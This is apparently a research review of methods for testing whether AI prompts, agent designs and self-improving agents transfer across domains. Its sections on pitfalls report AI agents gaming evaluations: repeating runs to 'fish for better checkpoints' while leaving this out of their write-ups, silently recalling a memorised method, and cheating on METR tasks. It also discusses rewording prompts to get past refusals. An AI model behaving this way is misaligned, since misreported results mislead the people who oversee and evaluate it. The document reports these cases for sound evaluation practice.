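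Repeated runs can make the result much more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that comes from the choice of tasks from the noise between runs on the same task. With k runs per task, the variance of each task's average score is roughly:

- variance = task variance + run variance / k

More runs shrink only the second term, but Wang found that it is usually the larger one in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison with one run each can detect is about 11 points. Pairing the results and averaging over many runs lowers that to between 2 and 4 points.

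The team should first average the five runs for each of the 100 programs, because repeated runs of the same program aren't independent tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) does this with 100 software engineering tasks and five runs per task, then estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the tasks. Related tasks should also be grouped. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) has 201 tasks built from 47 templates and treats the templates as the independent units. If the 100 programs were variations on 20 originals, the team would have to resample the originals, and the interval would usually be wider.

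Wording also adds uncertainty, because the Lean prompt is only one way to phrase its advice and a paraphrase might score differently. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied evaluations judged by an AI model and found that ignoring variation from the judge and the wording of its instructions made standard errors 53% to 70% too small. Prompts for agents may behave differently, but running two or three paraphrases in each arm would show how much the wording matters.

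A simple safeguard is to run the plain arm twice and compare the results. When Zhou and colleagues did this with their generic playbook, each run solved between 1.9% and 7.8% of tasks that the other failed. The Lean prompt's six losses therefore don't prove that it harms the agent on those six programs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of null test and also checks that its method can detect differences known to exist. It sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. A team that wants to report "no transfer" needs such a limit, because a wide interval that includes zero may also include a useful gain.

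The comparison with the generic prompt is the least certain. If the Lean prompt wins 14 programs and loses 10 against it, the 4-point advantage has an interval from about −6 to 14 points. The team would need nearly 1,200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, assuming one run per task and the same rate of disagreement. If three-quarters of the variance came from differences between runs, five runs per task would reduce the requirement to about 470 tasks. An experiment with 100 tasks can therefore show that a borrowed prompt beats no prompt, but rarely that the benefit came from the source domain.

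### Why the ratio is less certain still

The transfer ratio divides one uncertain gain by another. Suppose the auditing prompt beats the plain prompt on 26 programs and loses to it on 6, so its 20-point gain has an interval of about 10 to 30 points. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the usual interval based on the central limit theorem doesn't extend to ratios. Fieller's method, a standard alternative, gives a range of about 0.16 to 1.2 for the ratio, assuming a correlation of 0.4 between the two gains. The Lean prompt's gain could therefore be anywhere from about a sixth of the auditing prompt's gain to slightly more than all of it.

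The ratio is meaningless when the target prompt adds almost nothing. If the auditing prompt had solved 22 programs, two more than the plain prompt, the Lean prompt's 12-point gain would give a ratio of 6, and each extra program the Lean prompt solved would raise the ratio by 0.5. If the auditing prompt had solved 20, the ratio would be undefined. The ratio can also be positive when both prompts do harm. If the source prompt solves 16 programs and the target prompt 18, both do worse than the plain prompt, but the ratio is (−4)/(−2) = 2.

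Across the 16 optimised playbooks that Zhou and colleagues tested, the average improvement over the generic one was 0.1 points, which is too small to be a useful denominator. The team should always report the four scores, and should add a ratio only if the interval for the target prompt's gain is well clear of zero.

### Unequal compute

More statistics cannot fix an unfair comparison. OpenAI's July prompt allows 64 agents and discourages early stopping, so a prompt like it may score higher just because it uses more compute. A source arm that uses far more tokens or time than the plain arm is a sign of this problem.

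In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and groups of agents the same number of reasoning tokens. On questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or outperformed groups at every budget except the smallest. According to *PACE* (2026), which reanalyses their results, debate between agents led by 7.7 points with 100 tokens, but both systems' reasoning was cut short at that budget. Single agents led by 2.3 to 3.5 points with 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

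The result does not hold everywhere. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that groups of agents performed better at equal compute, with the largest gains on harder tasks. *PACE* attributes another disagreement between studies partly to the kind of task and partly to whether the researchers equalised tokens or rounds of work.

Runs with the same limit can use different amounts of money or compute. In an evaluation described in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, two agents stopped after spending $1,130 and $1,235. Tran and Kiela found that the visible reasoning of Gemini 2.5 levelled off well below the limit they had requested, which put single agents at a disadvantage against groups that made several calls. The harness in *GateTruth* (2026) checks the budget only between steps, so an agent can also exceed its limit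 during one long step. The team therefore has to record what each run actually used.

The best remedy is to give the plain arm the compute it would otherwise leave unused, as extra steps or attempts. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) did this for web agents by raising the plain agent's limit to 15 steps. The match was approximate, because nobody can predict how many tokens an agent will need for a task. The unmatched scores are also worth reporting, because a prompt that makes an agent persist necessarily uses more compute, and some users will happily pay for that. They should still know whether ten attempts with the plain prompt would do as well for the same money.

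The number of attempts can reverse a result. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model in an optimised harness with a larger model in a basic one on a legal classification test. With one attempt per task, the small model led by 16 points. With 64 attempts, the larger model led, solving 60% of the tasks at least once compared with the small model's 56%. The optimised harness had mostly made the small model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. The team should fix the number of attempts in advance, and score by "at least one success" only where the verifier can identify the successful attempt.

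### Answers the model already knows

A model may have seen the answer to a task in its training data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study by Epoch AI, shows how much this can matter and how hard it is to notice. In one test, agents had to invent a better method for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

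The first two models had never seen the SDPO paper. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method also slowed training. When Owen and Bye adjusted for the extra time, the figure fell to 15%, so unequal compute accounted for more than half of the apparent gain. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

Newer models whose training data probably included the paper came out before Epoch AI finished the study. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the code it had been given for the name "SDPO" but did not mention the method in its write-up. Owen and Bye believe that memory accounts for most of its score. Astra may also be a better researcher than the older models, so the study cannot measure the effect of memory exactly. Recalling the method was not enough to match the original paper's results, which no model did. Claude Fable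 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results.

All four arms of a transfer experiment use the same model, so if that model has memorized the flaws in the target programs, every arm scores high and the differences between them shrink. A source prompt that encourages the agent to recall known results causes a subtler problem. The agent recalls more answers with that prompt than with the others, and the higher score looks like the result of a better search strategy.

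One sign of leakage is a sharp drop in scores on tasks that appeared after the model's training cutoff. Another is an agent that names a method or goes straight to the crucial step without working it out. The team has to look for this in the full record of the run, because nothing in Astra's write-up indicated it.

New or unpublished tasks are the safest remedy. For auditing, the team can plant new flaws in newly written programs. The evaluation that R&D World describes used questions from unpublished conference papers and had the papers' original authors review the agents' work. For older tasks, the team needs to know when the model's knowledge ends. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* estimates this by quizzing models on events with known dates, and puts it at around late February 2026 for the GPT-5.6 family. Later training stages may add newer material, so it is wise to leave a margin.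 Agents with web access can also look up an answer during the run, which the team can prevent by blocking access or detect by logging it.

### Hidden human steering

People can help an agent in ways the final account may not mention, such as restarting a run that has gone wrong, suggesting a more promising direction, or choosing which of several answers to submit. Public claims often leave the extent of this help unclear. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reported that a brief prompt had been enough for the task, then added an update in which an OpenAI employee gave context on the model's autonomy.

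In a transfer experiment, human steering does the most damage when one arm gets more of it than the other. A researcher who hopes that the Lean prompt will work may watch its runs more closely and step in more often when they go wrong. Extra messages, unexplained restarts or missing runs in one arm are signs of this. Researchers can guard against it by writing every human message in advance, logging everything, and keeping the person who supervises the runs from knowing which prompt is in use.

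Someone who adapts the source prompt for auditing can also add their own knowledge to it. A fixed rule about what they may change limits this, and they should not see the test programs. If the rewrite is larger, the team needs an extra experimental arm whose prompt contains only that person's additions.

AI agents can also report results selectively. In Epoch AI's study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Fable 5's reasoning described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The team should therefore count every run itself rather than rely on an agent's summary.

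### A weaker verifier in one domain

Lean rejects an incomplete proof, but a test for a software flaw may accept a report that exposes nothing important. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* reports a similar problem with IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Several prompts developed for other tasks scored well on it because the automatic checker was permissive, and those scores could easily be mistaken for evidence of transfer.

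If a verifier accepts the same share of wrong answers in every arm, and the agent always answers, its mistakes shrink a real transfer gain but do not create a false one. If the verifier accepts one wrong answer in five, a true gain of 12 points is measured as 9.6.

With a lax checker, a prompt can raise the score just by making the agent answer more often. Suppose the agent solves 20 of 100 programs with either prompt. With the plain prompt, it also gives 40 wrong answers and leaves 40 programs unanswered. With the Lean prompt, which forbids partial results, it gives 80 wrong answers. If the checker passes one in five wrong answers, it accepts 8 with the plain prompt and 16 with the Lean prompt. The scores are then 28 and 36, although the agent solved the same number of programs with each prompt.

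Before the experiment, the team can test the verifier by submitting answers known to be wrong. Afterwards, an expert should examine a sample of accepted answers from every arm. The sound programs help here too. One direction of the experiment may still use a stricter verifier than the other, so a 12-point gain on programs may not represent the same improvement as a 12-point gain on theorems.

Cheating is a harder case because the scoring rule can determine the result. The independent evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure how long software tasks could be, in human working time, for GPT-5.6 Sol to complete them half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a result of about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these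 a robust measurement. If one prompt leads to more cheating than another, the scoring rule could create or erase a transfer gain, so the team has to choose the rule before the runs begin.

### Refusals that look like failed transfer

In sensitive fields such as software security, a model may refuse a task it could do. OpenAI rates the whole GPT-5.6 family as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards adapted to each model. Access also depends on who is asking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) explains that OpenAI planned for GPT-5.5 to accept worrying security requests only from people the company had vetted.

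A borrowed prompt can accidentally change the number of refusals. An instruction to "attack" every candidate proof is harmless in mathematics, but the same word might trigger a safeguard in an audit. Mathematical language could also make a request look more innocent than the plain version, which would raise the source prompt's score without making it any better at finding flaws.

Refused runs are usually short and cheap. *GateTruth* similarly reports that the model Llama 4 Maverick met none of eight objectives at almost no cost, and infers that the agent probably gave up early. Because a run can be cheap for reasons other than refusal, the team also has to read the output.

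The team should then report two scores, one for all programs and one that excludes any program the agent refused with either prompt, so that the comparison stays paired. Suppose the agent solves 20 of 100 programs with each prompt, but refuses 25 with the Lean prompt and none with the plain one. The transfer gain on the full set is zero. If the agent solved 5 of those 25 with the plain prompt, then the Lean prompt leads by 20 to 15 on the other 75. The first score describes what a user would get, and the second describes how the search strategy performs on programs the agent was willing to examine. The second score doesn't apply to the full set, because the remaining programs may be easier or less sensitive than the excluded ones.

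Getting approved access is better than rewording a prompt until the model complies, because rewording changes what the experiment is testing. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol used both the final model and what OpenAI called a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. A team with that kind of access should run all four arms on the same version, because changing the model between arms would bring back the problem that the first step of the procedure was meant to prevent.

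## Experiments with optimised prompts

Most of the controlled evidence on transfer comes from prompts that an algorithm has tuned. These prompts are convenient to study because tuning already requires a baseline and a way of scoring answers, so trying the finished prompt on another task takes little extra work, and no one adds knowledge of the new field while adapting the prompt. However, the tasks are mostly small, such as competition problems, factual questions and customer reviews, and far from open conjectures or full audits.

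### How an algorithm improves a prompt

The basic loop is to propose a wording, score it on example tasks, revise it and keep the best version. Algorithms differ mainly in how they revise. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, has a language model read the records of failed attempts and write down what went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

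1. The algorithm divides the example tasks into a feedback set, which it learns from, and a selection set, which it uses only to compare prompts. It scores the starting prompt on the whole selection set.
2. It picks a prompt to revise. For each selection task it notes which prompts have the highest score so far. It discards any prompt that another one matches or beats everywhere, then draws one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks.
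3. It runs the chosen prompt on a handful of feedback tasks and records the reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages.
4. A language model reads the prompt and these records, diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.
5. The algorithm runs the new version on the same handful of tasks. If the score has risen, the new version joins the pool and the algorithm scores it on the whole selection set. Otherwise it is dropped.
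6. The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

The rule in step 2 keeps a prompt with a low average score if it is the only one that solves some task, so a later revision can build on what it does right. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, GEPA improved scores by an average of 12.4 points with this rule and 6.1 points when it always revised the current best prompt.

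One of GEPA's prompts shows what the loop tends to produce. It began as a single sentence telling the model to write a search query, given a question and a summary of the documents found so far, and ended up about a page long. Some of its advice would suit almost any research, such as looking for the missing fact instead of rephrasing the question. Other advice is specific to the task, such as searching for the wider region when the question is about that region but the summary gives the population of a small parish. OpenAI's graph theory prompt also mixes general and specialised instructions. An optimiser isn't rewarded for separating the two, because its scores come only from the source domain.

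### Earlier work with learned vectors

The first systematic transfer experiments used soft prompts, which contain no words. A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors placed in the input, and training adjusts their numbers until the model does better on a task. The trained vectors need not correspond to any readable instruction.

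*SPoT* (Vu et al., 2022) tested soft prompts on 26 language tasks and 160 pairs of source and target tasks. Both it and *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su et al., 2022) found that soft prompts transferred mainly between similar tasks. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts* (Li et al., 2023) studied readable prompts and found that an optimised prompt can fail when the data change, even if the task stays the same.

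The results for vectors may not carry over to prompts like OpenAI's. Training a soft prompt requires access to the model's internals, which the makers of closed models do not provide. The vectors also depend on how a particular model represents language. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) moved soft prompts for image tasks from one Qwen model to a newer one. On the newer model, they raised the average score by only 0.8 points, with a gain of 5.3 on sports images and a loss of 2.9 on industrial ones. The paper concludes that most of their value was tied to the original model. The vectors still transferred better than a written description of what they did, so putting a prompt into words does not automatically make it portable.

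The older language models in those experiments were also much worse at following written instructions. A present-day model can read a paragraph of advice about checking sources and apply it to a subject the author never considered, but the newer experiments show mixed results on whether this helps.

### New tasks in the same field

An optimiser can raise its score by finding a good rule or by copying the answers to its examples into the prompt. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. Their agent, built on GPT-5.4, searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. The optimiser, GEPA, learned from 24 tasks and used another 24 to choose between versions of the prompt. They then tested the chosen version on 500 tasks about entirely different topics.

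The score rose from 0.702 to 0.781 out of 1, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). Two more optimisation runs gave gains of 0.130 and 0.112. The first run had appeared to gain 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose the winning prompt, which overstates the benefit by a factor of about 2.6.

Lumer and colleagues found that nearly half of the winning prompt was an answer key listing training questions with their answers. The prompt gained just 0.090 on the questions the key covered, about the same as on new topics, so the key probably did not inflate the score. The useful part was a short set of rules telling the model to put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, and check that the cited page supports it. A version with only these rules kept 0.047 of a 0.083 gain on 100 new tasks, but both the 0.047 and the remaining 0.036 could easily be noise.

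These rules sound like advice any careful editor would give, and Lumer and colleagues did not test an independently written generic prompt. The experiment therefore shows that GEPA can find rules that work on new topics, but not that finding them required GEPA. Compute was also unequal, since in a small check the agent used about a third more tokens per question with the optimised prompt.

The kind of feedback may matter more than the algorithm. GEPA normally received separate comments on whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. When Lumer and colleagues replaced these comments with a single number, the gain on new topics fell from 0.075 to −0.021. They ran each version only twice, so this evidence is weak. If the result holds up, prompts tuned against a verifier that gives reasons for rejection, such as Lean's error messages, should transfer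 better than prompts tuned against one that returns only pass or fail.

Optimisers also add narrow rules that do harm. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a counting task, where "count tomatoes as vegetables" is useful only once, unlike the general rule "list each item before counting". Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and on school word problems, then tested them on puzzles with five or seven objects and on other sets of word problems. A generic instruction to think step by step beat the prompts from TextGrad, an older optimiser, in 14 of 24 comparisons, lost in seven and tied in three. Fu and colleagues' own method, which filters out narrow rules during tuning, beat the generic instruction in 21 of the 24.

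All the models in that test were small and differed from the model used for tuning, so the task and the model changed at the same time. The test also had no comparison arm with prompts tuned on the target task.

The source task also affects how well a prompt transfers. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026), prompts tuned on complicated tasks transferred best to other tasks in the same game, because they dealt with getting lost and coordinating several steps, problems that came up in all the tasks. A prompt tuned on opening doors was mostly about keys and doors and did not transfer well.

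### Why some tasks barely respond to prompts

Some target tasks hardly respond to any prompt, borrowed or not. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain this by splitting the variation in measured scores into luck and real differences between prompts. Suppose N prompts each get M attempts at one problem. Let pₙ be the true chance of a correct answer with prompt n, and p̄ the average of those chances. The expected variance of the measured scores is:

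- luck: (N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M
- real differences: (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

If two prompts have success rates of 50% and 60%, the real-difference term is 0.0025. With eight attempts per prompt, the luck term is about 0.0153, six times as large, so an optimiser will often keep the worse prompt. With 128 attempts per prompt, the luck term falls to about 0.001, and it is usually clear which prompt is better.

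Gao and colleagues found that on IFBench, the test of following precise instructions, real differences between prompts were much larger than random variation. On AIME, a mathematics competition, random variation was larger. Using more AIME problems made the real differences even harder to detect, because a prompt that helped with one problem often hurt with another and the effects cancelled out. Accordingly, GEPA improved the small model Qwen3-4B on IFBench but not on AIME. However, Agrawal and colleagues reported a gain on AIME with GPT-4.1 mini, from 49.3% to 59.3%.

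*p1* addresses this by tuning prompts on the few problems where wording matters most. A prompt tuned on two problems from the 2024 competition raised Qwen3-4B from 47.0% to 54.0% on the 2025 competition, and from 40.7% to 45.4% on a round of a different contest, HMMT. Other gains on the 2025 competition were smaller. Another well-chosen pair of problems gave 50.1%, and the best prompt for a smaller model added little more than a point.

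The successful prompt contains almost no mathematics. It tells the model to think aloud and to include its doubts, dead ends and backtracking. By the definitions used here, it is close to a generic prompt, although an algorithm found it while working on mathematics. It might therefore help in other fields, but Gao and colleagues tested it only on competition problems and did not compare it with a handwritten generic prompt.

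### Across different fields

Few papers take a prompt tuned in one field and test it unchanged in another. *Transfer-Prompting* (2025), for example, tunes prompts on source tasks and then tunes the best of them again on the target tasks, so its results include the benefit of this second round of tuning.

*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* swapped its prompts among four tasks without changing them. The prompts scored between 64 and 87 on their own tasks. On HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several documents) and HoVer (judging whether claims are supported), no prompt from another task scored above 12. On PUPA, a test of removing private information from requests, prompts from other tasks scored about 50, while PUPA's own prompt scored 70.

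A prompt tuned on PUPA scored zero on HoVer, where random verdicts should be right about half the time. The model was probably giving no verdicts at all, rather than following bad advice, because its instructions told it to rewrite a request. The experiment fairly tests reusing prompts verbatim, but not reusing them as templates, because it kept the original task statements. It also includes prompts tuned on the target task but no plain or generic prompts, so its results can't be used to calculate a transfer gain.

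Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, and tasks closer to real work. They used GEPA to tune an agent's prompt on 12 hard command-line tasks, including recovering a password and fixing a vulnerability. They then added ten tasks, including two attacks on an old cipher, a protein assembly problem and a graphics program. The tuned prompt raised the success rate on the original 12 tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%, but on all 22 tasks its success rate was 54.5%, slightly below the starting prompt's 56.8%.

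These rates imply that the agent succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts on the ten new tasks with the tuned prompt and in 10 of 20 with the original. A difference of three successes is far too small to establish negative transfer, but the contents of the tuned prompt support that interpretation. It had grown from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about particular tasks, with details that seemed to come directly from the original 12 tasks. Another optimiser in the comparison made general repairs to the harness, such as better handling of malformed tool calls, and the agent's score on all 22 tasks rose to 68.2%.

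After further tuning on all 22 tasks, GEPA reached 72.7%. This serves as a target-tuned arm, but the score is inflated because the agent was tested on the tasks used for tuning. There was no generic arm. All three researchers work for the company that makes the optimiser that came first, which is a reason to want a replication.

The study closest to a full four-arm design is older and uses a very small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. In *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning*, Choi, Baek and Hwang (2025) optimised system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before any task statement. Their method alternates between improving the prompts for individual source tasks and improving one system prompt that must work with all of them. The table gives average scores on 14 new tasks in five domains. In the last column, the system prompt is the default and the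 task prompts are tuned on examples of the target tasks.

| Domain | Default prompt | "Think step by step" | System prompt tuned on all five domains | System prompt tuned on this domain | Task prompts tuned on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 33.3 | 34.2 | 39.1 | 43.0 | 45.1 |
| Customer reviews | 37.4 | 34.0 | 64.9 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| Reasoning | 42.8 | 48.3 | 49.5 | 52.2 | 64.0 |
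| Safety classification | 25.0 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 | 59.9 |
| Answering from a given text | 13.4 | 14.0 | 8.6 | 16.4 | 17.5 |

The system prompt tuned on all five domains improved performance in four of them but reduced it in the fifth, answering from a given text. On reviews, it achieved 87% of the gain from tuning on the target domain, while the generic instruction reduced performance. On reasoning, it achieved 32%, a gain of 6.7 points, of which "think step by step" alone supplied 5.5.

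Choi and colleagues had tuned this prompt on other tasks from each domain, so they ran a stricter test in which they tuned on three domains and tested on others. The prompts still beat the baselines, including the step-by-step instruction on reasoning tasks, which had little in common with the source tasks. This is probably the best evidence that a readable prompt can help in a field it was not tuned on. In their main experiment, gains tended to be larger when the source and target tasks were more similar, with a correlation of 0.56, which fits the older results for vectors.

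Much of that benefit disappears once someone tunes the task prompts. The system prompt tuned on the same domain raised the average from 30.3 to 42.2 with untuned task prompts, but only from 52.4 to 55.2 with tuned ones. A borrowed prompt seems to supply many of the instructions that a good task prompt would, so it should be most useful for tasks that don't yet have a good prompt.

### Moving a prompt to another model

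*PromptBridge* (2025) found that prompts work less well when moved from one model to another. Later results mostly agree, but the size of the drop varies a lot.

GEPA's prompts transferred well between models in one test. Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts on Qwen3-8B and ran them on GPT-4.1 mini, where they raised the average score over six tasks by 9.0 points. Prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself raised it by 12.2 points, so the transfer ratio was 0.74. About half of the 9.0-point gain came from HotpotQA alone. On LiveBench-Math, one of the two mathematics tests, the prompt tuned on Qwen3-8B raised the score by 1.1 points, compared with 5.9 for the prompt tuned on GPT-4.1 mini.

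In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, 31 of 49 prompt transfers between models improved puzzle accuracy, 16 reduced it and two left it unchanged. The prompt from Jev 1.13 improved accuracy for all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 points.

*Beyond the Answer* (2026) tuned GEPA prompts for algebra and for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, using DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek's algebra score rose from 91.7% to 100%. A handwritten step-by-step prompt did better than the optimised one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both tests and for GLM 5 on algebra. The paper suggests that the prompts had adapted to DeepSeek-V3.2's tendencies. However, the percentages are all consistent with tests of only 36 questions, in which case DeepSeek answered three more algebra questions correctly.

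Stronger models may also have less to gain. Choi and colleagues' method, tuned separately for each model, added about 14 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 2.4 for GPT-4o mini. The prompts tuned on the smallest model added 14.2 points for Llama and 1.1 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini is already old, so large gains on small models are weak evidence that a current model would gain as much.

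### One instruction in several fields

The prompt "Think step by step" is the simplest example of a technique that spread from one field to others. It makes a model write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT), before answering. The meta-analysis *To CoT or not to CoT* (2024) pooled results from more than 100 papers and found that the technique helped mostly in mathematics and logic, with much smaller gains elsewhere.

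The table from Choi and colleagues shows a similar pattern, with a gain of 5.5 points on reasoning, almost no gain on answering from a given text and a loss of 3.4 points on reviews. The effect also depended on the model. Averaged over reviews and reasoning, the instruction raised Qwen 2.5's score by 7.3 points and lowered GPT-4o mini's by 1.3. Models trained to reason before answering already do this without the instruction, so they have even less to gain from it.

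This causes a problem for the generic arm of a transfer experiment. An instruction to reason in steps contains no mathematics, yet it can raise scores on mathematical tasks by several points and lower them on others. If the same generic prompt is the baseline in both directions, it may be harder for a borrowed prompt to beat when the target is mathematics than when it is another field. A prompt from mathematics could then appear to transfer to the other field better than it does. One remedy is to write several generic prompts and use the one that performs best on separate training tasks for each target as that target's baseline.

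## Experiments with evolved agent designs and written procedures

Prompt optimisers change only a prompt's wording, by proposing edits, testing them and keeping those that score well. The same loop can also rewrite a harness or a playbook, and so change the whole search strategy.

Researchers could transfer either the finished design or the improver from the loop to another field. The design is a frozen agent or playbook. The improver is the process of analyzing failures, deciding what to change and testing the change. Suppose a loop has produced a good agent for proving theorems. Transferring the design means using that agent to find flaws in software. Transferring the improver means using it to improve a basic software-auditing agent, which requires training tasks in the new field.

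### Moving a finished design

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, ran one of the first direct tests. Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, works like this:

1. An archive starts with well-known handmade designs, such as step-by-step reasoning and a debate between copies of the model.
2. A language model called the meta agent reads the archive, describes a new design and writes it as a Python function. It reviews its own draft twice for novelty and mistakes.
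3. The program runs the design on validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent has up to five tries at repairing it.
4. The design joins the archive with its score, and the loop starts again.

Hu and colleagues ran a separate 30-round search for agent designs on each of four subjects, then tested the three best mathematics designs, unchanged, on the other three. GPT-4 wrote the designs and GPT-3.5 ran them, so the scores are out of date. The set-up is still unusually good for measuring transfer, because the mathematics designs can be compared with designs tuned to each subject.

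*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has a coding agent edit its own code for 80 rounds, without a separate meta agent. An archive keeps every version that can still edit code. The paper evolves agents on SWE-bench, where an agent resolves reported issues in real Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. It then tests each evolved agent on the other benchmark.

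The table uses the mathematics design that scored highest on mathematics, because choosing among the three mathematics designs after seeing the target scores would overstate how well the design transfers. The starting design is step-by-step reasoning in the first three rows and the unmodified coding agent in the last two.

| Source and target | Starting design | Borrowed design | Design evolved on the target | Transfer ratio |
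|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics to reading comprehension | 64.2 | 70.4 | 79.4 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics to exam questions in many subjects | 65.4 | 62.4 | 69.6 | Target gain too uncertain |
| Mathematics to graduate-level science | 29.2 | 28.6 | 34.6 | Target gain too uncertain |
| SWE-bench to Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 | 30.7 | 0.89 |
| Polyglot to SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 | 50.0 | 0.15 |

Only the first three rows cross between subjects, and only reading comprehension shows a gain. The borrowed design scored higher there than the best handmade one (65.8) and slightly higher than a prompt that an optimiser had tuned on reading comprehension itself (69.1). On the two exam-style tests, all three mathematics designs scored about the same as the handmade ones. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge those questions need, which no arrangement of model calls can supply. Their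 results are consistent with this, since even the designs evolved on those subjects gained only four or five points.

The two programming rows are transfer between tasks by the definitions used here, and transfer was much stronger from SWE-bench to Polyglot than in the other direction. SWE-bench problems can require edits to several files in an unfamiliar codebase, while a Polyglot exercise mostly involves writing one file. The agent evolved on SWE-bench had gained finer editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing among them, which would help on either benchmark. Evolving on one-file exercises put little pressure on the other agent to get better at navigating a project. Similarly, among prompts tuned for games, those tuned on complicated tasks transferred best.

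The 0.15 is probably a little too low, because the 50.0 comes from tasks that the search used to pick its winner. The benchmarks were also run with different models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench and o3-mini for Polyglot, so changing the benchmark probably changed the model too.

Transfer also affects whether a search is worth its cost. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, found that automated design cost less overall than handmade agents on only two datasets, and only after more than 15,000 uses. A design that worked in five fields could spread the cost of the search across them. They also found that showing the meta agent every earlier design, as Meta Agent Search does, worked worse than showing it none.

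### Moving the improver

A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, evolved such programs on two jobs at once, predicting whether conferences had accepted AI papers and writing the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. They then moved the programs to a third job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, where the score is the share of grades that agree with those of human experts.

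The transferred task agents scored zero when they arrived. The researchers then froze the meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to produce better graders. They tried every combination of old and new parts, with five runs of each:

| Carried over from the source domains | Median gain after 50 rounds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
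| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

This experiment separates the effect of an agent's design from that of its improver more clearly than any other in the literature covered here, and almost all the benefit came from the improver. The improver had learned to log scores across versions and to keep notes, including diagnoses of changes that had gone too far, and these practices don't depend on robots or conference papers. Agents transferred in the same way from a hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine had a median gain of zero.

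The size of the gain is misleading, however. The starting grader scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so that score doesn't measure how well the underlying model can grade. Some of the 0.62 therefore comes from the improver fixing the format. How much is unclear without a run in which someone corrects only the format by hand. A grader built by hand for this benchmark scored 0.67, more than any of these.

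Most of the gap also closed with more time. When the meta agent could rewrite itself for 200 rounds, hyperagents with experience from the source domains reached 0.64 and hyperagents starting from nothing reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experience seems to have sped up progress more than it improved the final grader. That speed is still useful in a field where every round takes a day of computing or an expert's afternoon.

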